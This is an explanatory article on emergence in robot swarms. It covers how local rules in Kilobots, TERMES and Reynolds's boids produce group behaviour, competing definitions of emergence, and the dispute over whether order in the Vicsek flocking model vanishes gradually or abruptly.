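# Emergence in Robot Swarms: How Local Interactions Change Group Behaviour, and How to Predict, Detect and Certify It

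## Robot swarms and the step from one robot's rules to the group's behaviour

A robot swarm is a group of many mostly similar robots that act on local information, with no central controller. Swarm robotics, the field that designs such groups, grew out of the study of collective behaviour in animals. Its early experiments mainly served to check biologists' models, but it has since become more of an engineering field. IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, lists demining, search and rescue, surveillance, and planetary or underwater exploration among the jobs that might suit a swarm.

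Engineers program a swarm by writing rules for individual robots. A local rule determines how a robot acts on what it senses or hears nearby. A local interaction is any influence of one robot on another, through sensing, messages, contact or marks in the environment. Group-level properties, such as alignment, consensus, density and throughput, are features of the whole swarm that no single robot has. Researchers call it emergence when interactions among the robots create or change such a property, though they disagree about the exact definition of the term.

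They also disagree about what counts as a swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) compares a drone light show with a murmuration of starlings. Engineers tend to call both swarms because both produce a coordinated display, while biologists and psychologists look at the process behind the display and reject the light show. By the definition above, a light show is not a swarm if each drone flies a precomputed path.

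### What "local" means

In 2014 a Harvard group presented the Kilobots, 1,024 robots a few centimetres across that arrange themselves into flat shapes such as a starfish or the letter K. Each robot sends messages by bouncing infrared light off the table to robots within about ten centimetres, or roughly three robot-widths. The receiving robot can estimate the sender's distance from the brightness of the light, but not its direction. According to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*, four robots mark the origin of a coordinate system and every other robot receives a picture of the target shape. Without any robot having a view of the whole group, they form the shape using simple behaviours: moving along the edge of the group, tracking their distance from the origin, and working out their position relative to neighbours.

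Robots can also influence one another without any messages. TERMES, another Harvard system, had three climbing robots build structures such as towers and pyramids out of foam bricks. Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) lists the rules each robot follows. The robot circles the structure until it finds the first "seed" brick, climbs up, attaches a brick at any vacant point that meets certain local geometric conditions, climbs off and repeats. Each new brick changes the structure that the next robot finds, and so changes where the next brick can go. Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination stigmergy, and termites use it to build their mounds. Robots in Swarm-bots, an older European project, relied on direct contact instead. Up to 20 of them could attach themselves to one another and move objects together.

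### Why designers want swarms

IRIDIA expects three benefits from robot swarms and gives a mechanism for each. Swarms should tolerate faults, because no robot is a leader or has a fixed role that the others depend on. They should keep working as the group grows or shrinks, because each robot interacts only with the peers in its range, and the number of those peers stays about the same. And they should cope with unfamiliar places, because they need no pre-installed communication network or positioning system. The second benefit holds only if adding robots does not greatly change how densely they are packed. Putting twice as many robots into the same room changes what each robot senses, even though the program is the same.

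The usual alternative to local rules is a central computer that sees the whole scene or talks to every robot. According to Harvard SEAS, central control can make a group more efficient and help it recover from problems quickly, but it becomes harder to operate as the number of robots and the size of their territory grow, and in a remote or dangerous place its failure could stop every robot. If one TERMES robot breaks, the others keep working, and the same instructions would work for five robots or five hundred. Radhika Nagpal, who led both Harvard projects, thought that something between central and fully decentralised control might turn out best.

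These benefits seem to be reasons to try the approach, not evidence that it has worked in practice. According to IRIDIA's overview from about 2014, nobody had yet adopted swarm robotics for real-world problems. Its suggested causes included hardware limits, the lack of an engineering method and the absence of any business case.

### Reynolds's flock

The best-known illustration of how individual rules produce group behaviour comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds, then at the computer maker Symbolics, needed to animate a flock of birds and did not want to script every bird's path by hand. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, here in order of priority:

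1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

At each step, every rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction, scaled down by a "strength" between zero and one. The first version of the program averaged the three requests. This worked under ordinary conditions but failed in emergencies, because a request to go left could cancel a request to go right, and the boid would fly into the obstacle. Reynolds then limited each boid's total acceleration per step and granted the requests in order of priority until the limit was reached, starting with collision avoidance.

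The program contains no description of a flock, yet boids that start near one another gather, settle into a common heading and turn together, and small flocks merge into larger ones. A flock can also split to pass an obstacle, because each boid stays near its own neighbours and ignores the rest.

An earlier version of the model drew every boid towards the centre of the whole flock instead of the centre of its nearby flockmates. This gave each boid more information than a real bird has. The motion looked wrong because all the members of a widely scattered flock converged on the centre at once. Reynolds concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking depends on a limited, local view of the world.

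Feedback connects the individual rules to the group pattern. Positive feedback amplifies a change. If a few neighbouring boids happen to head north, velocity matching turns the boids around them towards the north, and those turn others, so a chance agreement among a few can spread through the flock. Ant trails grow by the same process, as each ant that follows a trail and adds to it makes the next ant more likely to follow. Negative feedback opposes a change. When boids drift apart, the third rule pulls them together, and when they crowd, the first rule pushes them apart, so the spacing settles in between. How smoothly it settles depends partly on how attraction and repulsion vary with distance. Reynolds at first weighted both in direct proportion to distance, and the flock bounced as if on springs. When he switched to the inverse square of the distance, which gives near neighbours far more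 influence than distant ones, the motion became calmer.

Positive feedback can also work against a designer. Kilobots travelling along the edge of the waiting group sometimes pushed stationary robots out of place. This left sharp corners, which caught more passing robots and made the edge steadily more ragged.

Researchers call the level of individual robots the micro level and the level of the whole swarm the macro level. A micro model follows every robot, usually in a computer simulation, and can require a lot of computation. With 80 boids, Reynolds's simplest method needed 6,400 comparisons between pairs at every step, and doubling the flock would have quadrupled that number. A macro model instead follows a summary of the swarm, such as the share of robots that are searching, carrying or resting at each moment. It needs much less computation but loses any detail the summary omits.

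An order parameter is the simplest macro description, a single number for how organised the group is, usually running from 0 (disordered) to 1 (fully ordered). For flocks the common choice is polarization, which is the length of the average of all the robots' headings, each drawn as an arrow of length one. It is 1 when every robot heads the same way and close to 0 when the headings point everywhere and cancel. One number may not be enough to describe a group, however. In *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002) simulated groups that sometimes circled an empty centre, as barracuda and tuna do. Such a ring has low polarization, like a disorderly cloud of midges, because opposite headings cancel. They therefore added a measure of how strongly the group rotates about its centre, which is high for the ring and low for the cloud.

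### Changing one weight

The model by Couzin and colleagues is similar to Reynolds's, but it uses distances where Reynolds used strengths. Each simulated animal moves away from others within a small inner zone, aligns with those in a middle zone and moves towards those in an outer zone. The team simulated groups of 100 and widened only the alignment zone. As it widened, the group changed from a cloud with no common direction to a rotating ring, and then to a group that travelled together in parallel. The changes were abrupt. The ring appeared as the alignment zone's outer radius approached 1.5 times the radius of the inner zone, and changed to parallel motion at around 2.5 times.

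When the team then narrowed the zone again, the group stayed parallel through the settings that had earlier produced a ring, and then broke up into a cloud. The same program with the same settings therefore produced two different group behaviours, depending on what the group had been doing before, although no individual stored any record of that history. This makes an engineer's job harder, because knowing every robot's current settings may not be enough to predict what the swarm will do.

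Makiguchi and Inoue (2010), in *Numerical study on the emergence of anisotropy in artificial flocks*, varied the weights of Reynolds's rules. They simulated 100 agents moving in open three-dimensional space. At each step, an agent's new direction was a weighted sum of cohesion (staying close), alignment, separation (avoidance) and its current direction, whose weight was fixed at 1. They ran each setting 200 times from different starting positions and counted crashes, defined as two agents occupying the same point at the same time.

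| Resulting group | Cohesion | Alignment | Separation | Average crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 2,092 |
| Spread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synchronized | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flock | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The step from "spread" to "synchronized" changes only the alignment weight, from 0 to 1. The other steps change several weights at once, so they are weaker evidence about any one rule, and agents with no separation rule can be expected to pile into each other. But the program has the same form in all four rows. The code of an agent in the crowded group differs from that of an agent in the flock only in two constants, the weights for alignment and separation.

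*Moving and staying together without a leader* describes a model in which the cohesion and alignment weights have different effects. When the cohesion term was weak, even a very large flock in open space broke up into isolated wanderers. A stronger cohesion term kept the flock together, but the flock moved as a whole only when the alignment term was also large enough.

Makiguchi and Inoue also ran into a problem with order parameters. Field researchers had found that a starling's nearest neighbours are seldom directly in front of it or behind it, and they used a number that measures this bias. It equals one third when there is no bias and rises towards 1 as the bias grows. Their flock scored 0.744. Another choice of weights scored 0.931, apparently a better imitation of starlings, but averaged about 570 crashes. The number depends only on the directions of neighbours, not their distances,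 so it could not show that the agents were too close together. Makiguchi and Inoue concluded that judging a flock also requires a criterion that includes distance.

### Rules for one robot, requirements for the group

A customer specifies what a swarm should do as a group (the macro level), such as search a field, stay together or avoid blocking an exit, but the engineer can only write rules for individual robots (the micro level). IRIDIA treats this mismatch as central to swarm design. It also explains why testing one robot does not show whether the swarm meets the requirement.

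In the flocking model by Couzin and colleagues, an individual that detects no neighbours keeps its present heading, apart from a small random error. An individual with the setting that produces a ring and one with the setting that produces a parallel group therefore behave identically when tested alone, because the setting that differs has no effect until there are neighbours. A more careful test could place a few others around each individual and check that it turns as its rule prescribes. Both would pass, but the test would still not show which group will circle and which will travel. UFZ's *Definition Self-Organisation*, a passage from a 2003 book by Camazine and colleagues on self-organization in biology, makes the general claim that examining a system's components in isolation is not enough to understand an emergent property, because the property depends on their interactions.

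Testing a small group helps, but a trial with ten robots could miss a behaviour that a hundred would show. Couzin and colleagues tried groups of 10 to 100 and found the same kinds of behaviour at every size, but the range of settings that produced rings and the looser kind of parallel group tended to shrink as groups got smaller.

Many designers work by trial and error, repeatedly running the swarm and adjusting each robot's rule. Reynolds called the balance between the strengths of different rules "a precarious interrelationship that is difficult to adjust", and admitted that the surprises he enjoyed in his flocks became a nuisance as deadlines approached. The main automatic method lets a computer search for the rule, typically by evolving the parameters of a small neural network that controls each robot. The difficulty then lies in setting up the search so that it produces a swarm that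 does the job.

Vega and Nowzari wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked general design principles, and *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) lists understanding and controlling how individual robots' behaviour produces group behaviour as a central challenge. It adds that realistic tasks rarely call for one fixed pattern. A foraging swarm may have to spread out, find something, gather, carry it home and spread out again, so the designer has to get the transitions right as well as the patterns.

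There are exceptions for particular tasks. The TERMES software takes a drawing of the structure a user wants and generates local rules that provably build it. For the Kilobots, the Wyss Institute reports a mathematical proof that the individual behaviours lead to the right overall shape. Both results cover a limited class of shapes, and a proof about idealised robots doesn't guarantee how real ones will behave. Kilobots have trouble moving in a straight line, and their distance sensing varies from one robot to the next. Traffic jams and misplaced robots were rare in small groups but common in a group of a thousand, and the team had to add rules for neighbouring robots to detect and correct these errors.

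## What counts as emergence

Most of the field, including Vega and Nowzari, accepts the broad definition of emergence as the creation or change of a group-level property through interactions. The simulated group that switched from circling to travelling in parallel therefore counts, even though it was organised before and after the switch.

Researchers disagree about what else emergence requires. Some require the group property to be new in kind, others that it be impossible to work out without running the system, and others that it surprise an observer. Some have also tried to measure emergence with a number or define it with formal grammars. The choice of definition affects which changes to a robot's program call for a test of the whole group.

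### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), distinguishes three kinds of emergence. The least demanding, nominal emergence, covers any property that a whole can have but its parts cannot. For example, a cup of water can be fluid, but a single molecule cannot. Nominal emergence includes almost every group-level property, even those that are easy to derive. Being a circle is nominally emergent because the individual points have no shape, yet it follows directly from all the points lying at the same distance from one centre. Philosophers call properties that can be derived this easily "resultant".

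Weak emergence excludes these easy cases. A group property is weakly emergent if the parts and their rules fully determine it but there is no shortcut for predicting it. Anyone who knows the position and state of every part, and the rule by which each responds to its neighbours, can always predict the group's behaviour by simulation, applying the rules to every part one time step after another. A shortcut would be something like a formula that gives the state at any future moment directly.

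Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris in a way that makes it hard to tell whether it will grow forever. Bedau argues that one has to run it to find out. When run, it stops growing after 1,103 steps. If the rule instead made every cell alive at the next step regardless of its neighbours, one could know the result without a simulation.

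Bedau's definition depends on which shortcuts exist, whether or not anybody has found them. Discovering a new formula would correct people's beliefs about which properties are weakly emergent without changing the properties. A faster computer wouldn't change them either, since it would still have to work through every step. Weak emergence is therefore a fact about the system, but it is hard to establish because someone would have to rule out every possible shortcut. Bedau allows for degrees, and describes a slightly looser version for properties that have a shortcut in principle but that people must simulate in practice, as swarm engineers usually must.

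Strong emergence would require the whole to have causal powers that nobody could explain from its parts, even in principle. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Bedau sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science, and robot swarms give no obvious reason to invoke it.

Bedau also shows that a small change of rule can greatly alter the outcome. He ran three versions of the Game of Life from the same random start. Under the original rule, the pattern kept changing for many hundreds of steps before it settled. When he made survival require exactly three live neighbours, the pattern quickly shrank to a few small shapes that stood still or blinked. When he made both birth and survival require exactly two, a chaotic mixture of live and dead cells spread across the grid. Each altered rule gave the same kind of result from nearly every start, so a little experimentation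 was enough to predict the general outcome, though only a simulation could show the exact arrangement of cells. The original rule was harder to predict, because changing a single cell at the start could change the whole outcome. Weakly emergent behaviour can therefore be predicted to some extent, but that extent varies from rule to rule.

### Scope and resolution

Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects to explaining emergence through "levels" because researchers often identify levels by their emergent properties and then use the levels to explain those properties. He instead uses the scope of an observation, which is the set of components and the stretch of time it covers, and its resolution, which is the finest difference it can distinguish. He calls a property emergent if it appears in a description with broader scope or coarser resolution but not in the narrower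 or finer one.

Ryan then considers scope and resolution separately. If two descriptions differ only in resolution, the finer one already contains the property, and the observer just has to find the right way to summarise it. For instance, a list of every robot's heading determines the flock's polarization. Ryan calls such a property "weakly emergent" and regards it as a limitation of the observer. Bedau uses the same term for something that does not depend on any observer, so two papers that both describe a swarm as weakly emergent may be making opposite claims.

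Widening the scope can reveal properties that a sharper view cannot. A Möbius strip, a band with a single twist, has only one side. If the strip is made of triangles, removing any one of them leaves a surface with two sides. A sharper view of this smaller piece would not reveal one-sidedness, because the piece does not have it. Ryan calls such properties "novel" and looks for the smallest set of components that still has the property. That set can extend over time as well as space. For example, seeing that a movement repeats requires watching for longer than one full cycle.

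Under Ryan's account, components that act independently cannot produce an emergent property. He uses the word "emergence" only for a process in which a system gains or loses a novel property because something assembles it, breaks it down or changes the interactions among its components. Adding or removing robots would fit this description, as would rewriting an interaction rule. Ryan acknowledges that the boundary is often blurred in practice. A statistical property may have no exact minimum scope, only a range over which it becomes more definite, and many swarm properties are probably like this.

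### Emergence as surprise

A different approach comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and machines. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), complained that researchers used "emergence" too freely and sometimes used it to avoid explaining what they had seen. They proposed a test with three conditions, loosely modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence:

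1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language, such as "steer away from a close neighbour".
2. **Observation.** An observer who knows the design completely describes the running system in another language, such as "the flock parts around the obstacle".
3. **Surprise.** The connection between the two is not obvious to that observer.

Langton's ant passes the test. It is a simulated ant that moves over a grid, repaints each cell it lands on and turns left or right according to the cell's colour. After thousands of moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends in one direction without end. A wall-following robot with one program for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles fails the test. The roboticist Luc Steels had called its behaviour emergent because neither program refers to keeping a fixed distance from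 a wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows the two programs can easily foresee the result.

In their view, Reynolds's flocking boids clearly passed the test in 1987, but the technique later became so common in computer graphics that one could argue boids no longer pass.

### Six agents on a ring

Vega and Nowzari accept that scope and resolution matter, and add that the observer's knowledge of the hidden mechanism matters too. Their main example is a ring of six agents that circle a common centre, a behaviour called milling. The ring has radius 1, each agent moves at speed 1, and a lap takes 2π seconds, or about 6.3. At time t, agent i is at

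x = cos(iπ/3 + t), y = sin(iπ/3 + t), for i = 1 to 6.

The term iπ/3 places the six agents 60 degrees apart. Vega and Nowzari print π/6, or 30 degrees, which is evidently a slip. They describe the agents as evenly distributed around the circle, and 30-degree steps would put all six in one half of it.

To decide whether the group is milling, an observer who can see only positions over time calculates two quantities. One is the average speed. The other is "circliness", which compares the agents' distances from their centre of mass:

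circliness = (largest distance − smallest distance) / smallest distance.

The group is milling if its average speed is above zero and its circliness is exactly zero. With 60-degree spacing, the centre of mass is the centre of the ring and every robot is at distance 1 from it, so circliness is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. The average speed is 1, so the group is milling. With the printed 30-degree spacing, the centre of mass shifts towards the occupied half of the ring and the robots' distances from it range from about 0.41 to 1.04. Circliness is then about 1.52, so the group is not milling.

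Exact zero is an idealisation, so Vega and Nowzari used a threshold in a simulation that started from random positions. The group took about 100 seconds to cross it. A group can also show two behaviours at once. The six agents are all the same distance from their nearest neighbours, so they are also "diffusing" by a separate measure of even spacing.

### Four mechanisms, one set of tracks

The same tracks could come from very different mechanisms. Vega and Nowzari describe four.

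*One rigid object.* The six "agents" may be points on a single rotating body, like the ducks on a merry-go-round. An observer who can't see the platform would count six objects instead of one. A single rigid object has no interacting parts, so there is no emergence (Type 0).

*Agents that do not interact.* Six agents may each follow a force in the environment or a path planned in advance. Each agent's velocity depends only on its own position. In the example, an agent at (x, y) has velocity (−y, x), which carries it round the circle whatever the others do. Vega and Nowzari classify this as nominal emergence (Type I), because the group has many parts and forms a pattern, but there is no feedback between agents.

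In a one-bit sensor rule, each agent drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. Its sensor gives a 1 if at least one other agent is in a cone ahead of it, and a 0 otherwise. The agent turns at its maximum rate, one way on a 1 and the other way on a 0. It has no memory, measures no distances and has no information about a ring.

Some arithmetic shows how this could lead to a wide circle. An agent on its own never detects anything, so it keeps turning the same way. If its speed is 1 and its maximum turning rate is 2 radians per second, it drives in a circle of radius 0.5. Among other agents, it switches between left and right turns, which partly cancel. To follow a ring of radius 1, it must turn at an average of 1 radian per second, which it does if it spends three quarters of its time turning one way and one quarter turning the other. That ratio depends on how often other agents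 come into view, and so on the paths of agents running the same rule, rather than on a programmed value. Because each agent's motion depends on the others, Vega and Nowzari classify this as weak emergence (Type II).

With a controller designed to form the circle, each agent receives a target position to use as the centre and measures its own position relative to the target and its neighbours. One part of the controller drives the agent round the target and another maintains the angular spacing. There is feedback between agents, so this is also Type II.

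None of the four mechanisms involves strong emergence (Type III), which would require the set of objects and behaviours itself to change over time in ways that nobody could reduce to the parts.

Vega and Nowzari also judge whether each group is a swarm. They require several similar agents that sense and act for themselves, interact locally, produce a recognisable group behaviour and have no leader or external control. Only the one-bit group meets all of these conditions. They exclude the designed circle because its agents know what to do to create the group pattern. This seems debatable, since no agent in the circle directs another. The Kilobots would seem to fail for the same reason, since each holds a picture of the target shape.

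| Mechanism | Type of emergence | Swarm, according to Vega and Nowzari? | If one agent disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rigid object | None | No | The other five points keep turning with the object |
| No interaction | Nominal | No | The other five keep their exact tracks and leave a gap |
| One-bit sensor rule | Weak | Yes | Other agents' sensor readings change, and the ring may adjust or break up |
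| Designed circle | Weak | No | The controller acts to restore the prescribed spacing |

The last column follows from the mechanisms and offers a way to tell them apart, which footage of an undisturbed ring cannot do. Vega and Nowzari propose more generally that any group behaviour shown with one type of emergence could also be shown by some other system with the type below it.

Even within one research group, the use of these labels has changed. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024), by Vega, Nowzari and colleagues, calls the one-bit rule "simply" emergent and reserves "weakly" for more complex controllers, such as those that monitor distances to neighbours. A year later, Vega and Nowzari put both the rule and the more complex controllers in the same class.

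The one-bit rule is also less dependable than the example suggests. Robots with the same sensor can spread out instead if they use a different rule for turning the bit into an action. According to *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023), every demonstration of milling on real robots up to then had taken a lot of trial and error. *Indirect Swarm Control* (2023) reports that milling appears only under certain conditions, which researchers had not yet established, and *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) says the conditions are still not clearly characterised.

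### Does emergence disappear once people understand it?

If emergence depends on surprise, a behaviour should stop being emergent once people understand the system that produces it. Ronald and colleagues accept this for flocking. An engineer has reason to find this consequence awkward, because neither the boids' program nor the effect of altering one of its weights changed between 1987 and 1999.

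The surprise test can be partly defended, because its proponents care about how long the surprise lasts, and it sometimes persists. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine a robot that collects 72% of the rubbish in an office using a control program produced by an evolutionary search. The designer can measure that figure but cannot explain it in terms of sensors and motors, and could only run the search again for a different building. The surprise here is a lasting gap in understanding, which would matter to anyone who wanted to modify the robot.

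Some engineers who study large connected systems have argued that the definition of emergence should not depend on an observer. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* (2016), Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues count a phenomenon as emergent if it is of a new kind compared with what the parts do in isolation. One of their examples is a booking program that must lock both a payment record and a seat record. Some processes lock the payment first and others lock the seat first, and each runs correctly by itself. When both kinds run together, one can hold the payment while it waits for the seat, and another can hold the seat while it waits for the payment, so both wait forever. Computer scientists fully explained this deadlock around 1970, but Kopetz and colleagues still call it emergent because it still arises from the combination of processes.

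Vega and Nowzari take an intermediate position. They agree that it makes little sense for a classification to change as knowledge grows, and suggest always stating which body of knowledge it assumes. They nevertheless conclude that the type of emergence depends entirely on the observer's perception and knowledge. This seems too strong given their own definitions, because whether an agent's motion depends on other agents is a fact about the agents. An observer who takes the one-bit ring for a merry-go-round is mistaken, and removing one agent could show this. Their example does show that the mechanism cannot be identified from the tracks alone.

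### Does a drone light show count?

If any group pattern counts as emergence, then so does a drone light show in which the drones form a bird, because no single drone is shaped like a bird. The show is nominally emergent in Bedau's sense. It also appears to fit the definition by Kopetz and colleagues, read literally, because the bird is new in kind compared with any one drone.

The stricter accounts handle this case well. In Bedau's terms the bird is resultant, since anyone with the flight plans can work out the picture without simulating any interaction. Vega and Nowzari would place it in Type I if the drones only follow their paths. Ryan allows that a central controller can produce emergence, but he holds that if the property is already present in the controller's template, the system has only scaled it up.

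By Ryan's template criterion, the letter K that a thousand Kilobots form is arguably not emergent, because each robot already holds a picture of it. The K's ragged edges were not in that picture and came from contact between robots, so they could count as emergent. Similarly, if the drones in a light show also steer away from one another, they might cause a hold-up that appears in none of their flight plans.

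### A definition for someone changing a rule

Before changing an interaction rule, an engineer needs to know whether the change can affect the group, which depends on whether the agents interact. The ring of agents that ignore one another has no interaction rule to change. In the one-bit ring, any change to the rule or the sensor can alter what the other agents detect, and through them the whole group.

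Bedau's weak emergence, in its looser, practical form, is the most useful concept for deciding how to find out what the change will do. If a reliable shortcut exists, the engineer can calculate the result. If not, the engineer has to simulate or run the group under the new rule from many starting positions, since one run may not be typical. The strict version, in which no shortcut can exist, adds little for this purpose.

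The other accounts still help with particular decisions. Ryan's concept of minimum scope implies that a trial needs enough robots and enough time for the property to appear. Ronald and Sipper suggest that signs of emergence in a product should trigger a stringent review of how its makers test it. Lasting surprise is a reasonable warning sign, though a poor definition of emergence. Kopetz and colleagues add a principle that helps with diagnosing faults. If the whole behaves differently, something in the arrangement or interactions of its parts must also differ. The reverse does not hold, because many arrangements can produce the same group behaviour.

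Predicting a swarm's behaviour need not involve following every robot. Bedau gives the example of a transit strike that puts so many cars on the road that traffic jams. Each driver is stuck behind particular cars, but different cars would have produced the same jam, because the density of traffic had passed a critical level. Similarly, an engineer who knows such a threshold for a swarm can predict the effect of a change, although someone usually has to find the threshold by experiment first.

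## Flocking: how a small change in a local rule turns order into disorder

Flocks, like traffic, have a threshold, and theirs separates order from disorder. Much of what researchers know about it comes from a simple model that Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues published in 1995 in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*. Its only rule is that each agent heads the way its neighbours are heading, with some error. Unlike Reynolds's boids, the agents do not steer to avoid one another or to stay close together, so any order in the group comes from alignment alone.

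### The Vicsek model

The agents are points on a flat square. They start at random positions with random headings, and all move at the same constant speed. An agent that leaves through one side of the square re-enters through the opposite side. At each time step:

1. Each agent finds every agent within a fixed radius r, including itself, and works out their average heading.
2. It adds a random error and takes the result as its new heading.
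3. It moves forward by a fixed distance.

All the agents update at the same moment. For agent i, the heading rule is

θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθᵢ

where ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average heading inside the circle of radius r, and Δθᵢ is a new random number at each step, anywhere between −η/2 and η/2. The constant η sets the amount of noise. At η = 0 each agent adopts the average exactly. At η = 2π, a full turn, headings are completely random and the neighbours have no influence.

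The model treats each heading as an arrow and takes the direction of the summed arrows. Averaging the angles as plain numbers would turn headings of 350 and 10 degrees into 180, which is nearly opposite to both.

If u₁ to u_N are the headings of N agents, drawn as arrows of length one, the flock's order parameter, polarization, is

φ = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N

If four robots have headings of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, the cosines of their headings are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0. These add up to 2.37, as do the sines. The summed arrow therefore has a length of √(2.37² + 2.37²) ≈ 3.35, and φ = 3.35/4 ≈ 0.84.

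### More noise, fewer neighbours

Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 agents, using the radius r as the unit of length. In a square with sides of 25 and very little noise (η = 0.1), the agents formed small groups that each moved in its own direction. In a square with sides of 5, with the same program and noise level, all 300 moved in one direction. If the agents were evenly spread, each would have about 1.5 neighbours in the large square and nearly 40 in the small one. In a square with sides of 7 and much more noise (η = 2), the agents wandered randomly, though neighbours' headings were still somewhat correlated.

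The team also held the density constant and gradually lowered the noise in groups of 40 to 10,000 agents. As the noise fell, the agents went from moving in disorder to moving in a common direction. The team estimated the threshold for a very large group at η ≈ 2.9, about 46% of the noise that makes headings completely random. At that level, an agent can deviate from the average heading by up to 83 degrees either way. Order survives because the errors of several neighbours partly cancel when an agent averages their headings.

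The noise threshold depends on density. In *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007) argue that in a sparse group, a lone agent travels a distance of roughly speed divided by noise before its heading becomes random. For order to spread, it has to meet another agent before then, and the average gap between agents on a plane is 1/√density. The threshold should therefore grow with the square root of density, and their simulations matched this prediction. Spreading the same agents over four times the area would halve the noise level at which order disappears. A sparse swarm that stays ordered in a small test field could therefore become disordered in a larger one, even with the same code.

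Movement also affects whether a group can stay ordered. The Mermin-Wagner theorem in physics implies that arrows at fixed points on a plane, each aligning only with those nearby, cannot keep a common direction over long distances if there is any noise. Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez (2009), in *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems*, explain why flocks can. Two agents that are far apart now may meet later, so movement links distant parts of the group. They imitated this effect in a network of stationary agents by replacing some links between neighbours with links to random, distant agents. Any share of random links above zero allowed an ordered state, and without them there was none.

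### Gradual or abrupt?

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order disappears gradually. Just below the threshold η_c, the order parameter varied roughly as (η_c − η)^0.45, so it shrank smoothly to zero, falling by a factor of about 2.8 each time the distance to the threshold fell tenfold. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition. In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, order drops suddenly from a substantial value to almost nothing. The difference matters in practice because a swarm that loses order gradually would give its operators some warning.

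In 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté argued that earlier simulations had used too few agents to show a sudden drop in order. Chaté and colleagues later made this case in detail, using two agents per unit area and a step of half the radius. With about 8,000 agents, order faded smoothly, as Vicsek and his colleagues had found. With about 131,000 agents, it dropped suddenly at a noise level of about 48%. The change from a smooth to a sudden loss of order came when the square's sides were about 128 units long, enough to hold roughly 33,000 agents.

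To test for a jump they used a statistic called the Binder cumulant:

G = 1 − ⟨φ⁴⟩ / (3⟨φ²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over time. G is 2/3 if the order is steady and about 1/3 if headings on a plane are random. It falls much lower if the group alternates between an ordered and a disordered state. If φ is 0.5 for a fifth of the time and practically zero for the rest, ⟨φ⁴⟩ is 0.0125, ⟨φ²⟩ is 0.05, and G = 1 − 0.0125/0.0075, or about −0.67. Such a dip near the threshold is evidence that the two states coexist there.

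Both states were visible in large simulated flocks near the threshold, where dense bands of well-aligned agents travelled through a sparse background of agents moving at random. The bands have a typical width and do not fit in a small square. Chaté and colleagues found that the bands and the jump appeared at about the same size of square.

Part of the dispute concerned where the error enters the rule. In Vicsek's version, which Aldana and colleagues call intrinsic noise, an agent works out the average heading correctly and then steers wrongly. With extrinsic noise, the agent perceives its neighbours wrongly and then steers exactly by that perception. This amounts to adding a random arrow to the neighbours' average arrow before taking the direction of the result. If the neighbours all agree, their average arrow has length 1, and a random arrow of length 0.5 can turn it by at most 30 degrees.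 If they disagree and their average arrow has length 0.4, the same random arrow can turn it in any direction. Agreement thus reduces the effect of the noise, which produces more agreement. Both sides accept that the transition is abrupt with extrinsic noise.

Aldana and colleagues disagreed with Chaté and colleagues about intrinsic noise. On the network of stationary agents, the transition was gradual with intrinsic noise and abrupt with extrinsic noise, so Aldana and colleagues argued against extending results from one kind of noise to the other. Chaté and colleagues replied that the network was not a fair model of a flock. Their own simulations of moving agents, at larger sizes, showed an abrupt transition with both kinds of noise.

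Aldana and colleagues also reproduced the jump with 131,072 agents and suggested that the edges of the square caused it. When an agent that leaves on one side re-enters at the opposite point, a band can close on itself, which keeps it stable. When they made agents re-enter a fifth of a side further along, the jump disappeared with intrinsic noise but remained with extrinsic noise. This objection is serious but doesn't seem decisive. Chaté and colleagues saw bands in squares with reflecting walls on two sides, in three dimensions, and among agents that repel one another, although they used extrinsic noise for the test with walls. Shifting the re-entry point by the width of a band might also only increase the group size needed for a jump, which a test at one size could not rule out.

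Some researchers continued to defend the gradual transition. Baglietto, Albano and Candia (2012), in *Criticality and the Onset of Ordering in the Standard Vicsek Model*, reviewed studies of how the order parameter changes with group size and found the results consistent with a gradual transition. The agents' speed is one reason the question was hard to settle. With steps of only 0.03 of the radius, Aldana and colleagues still saw a gradual transition in a group of 131,044 agents. Chaté and colleagues confirmed a jump for steps down to about 0.05, but the group size needed to see it rose steeply as the agents slowed, and simulating smaller steps took too much computation.

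### Neighbours by rank instead of distance

Starlings and some other animals appear to respond to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away those are. Doubling all the distances in such a flock leaves every agent with the same neighbours, so density should not affect alignment. Many researchers therefore expected these flocks to change gradually between order and disorder.

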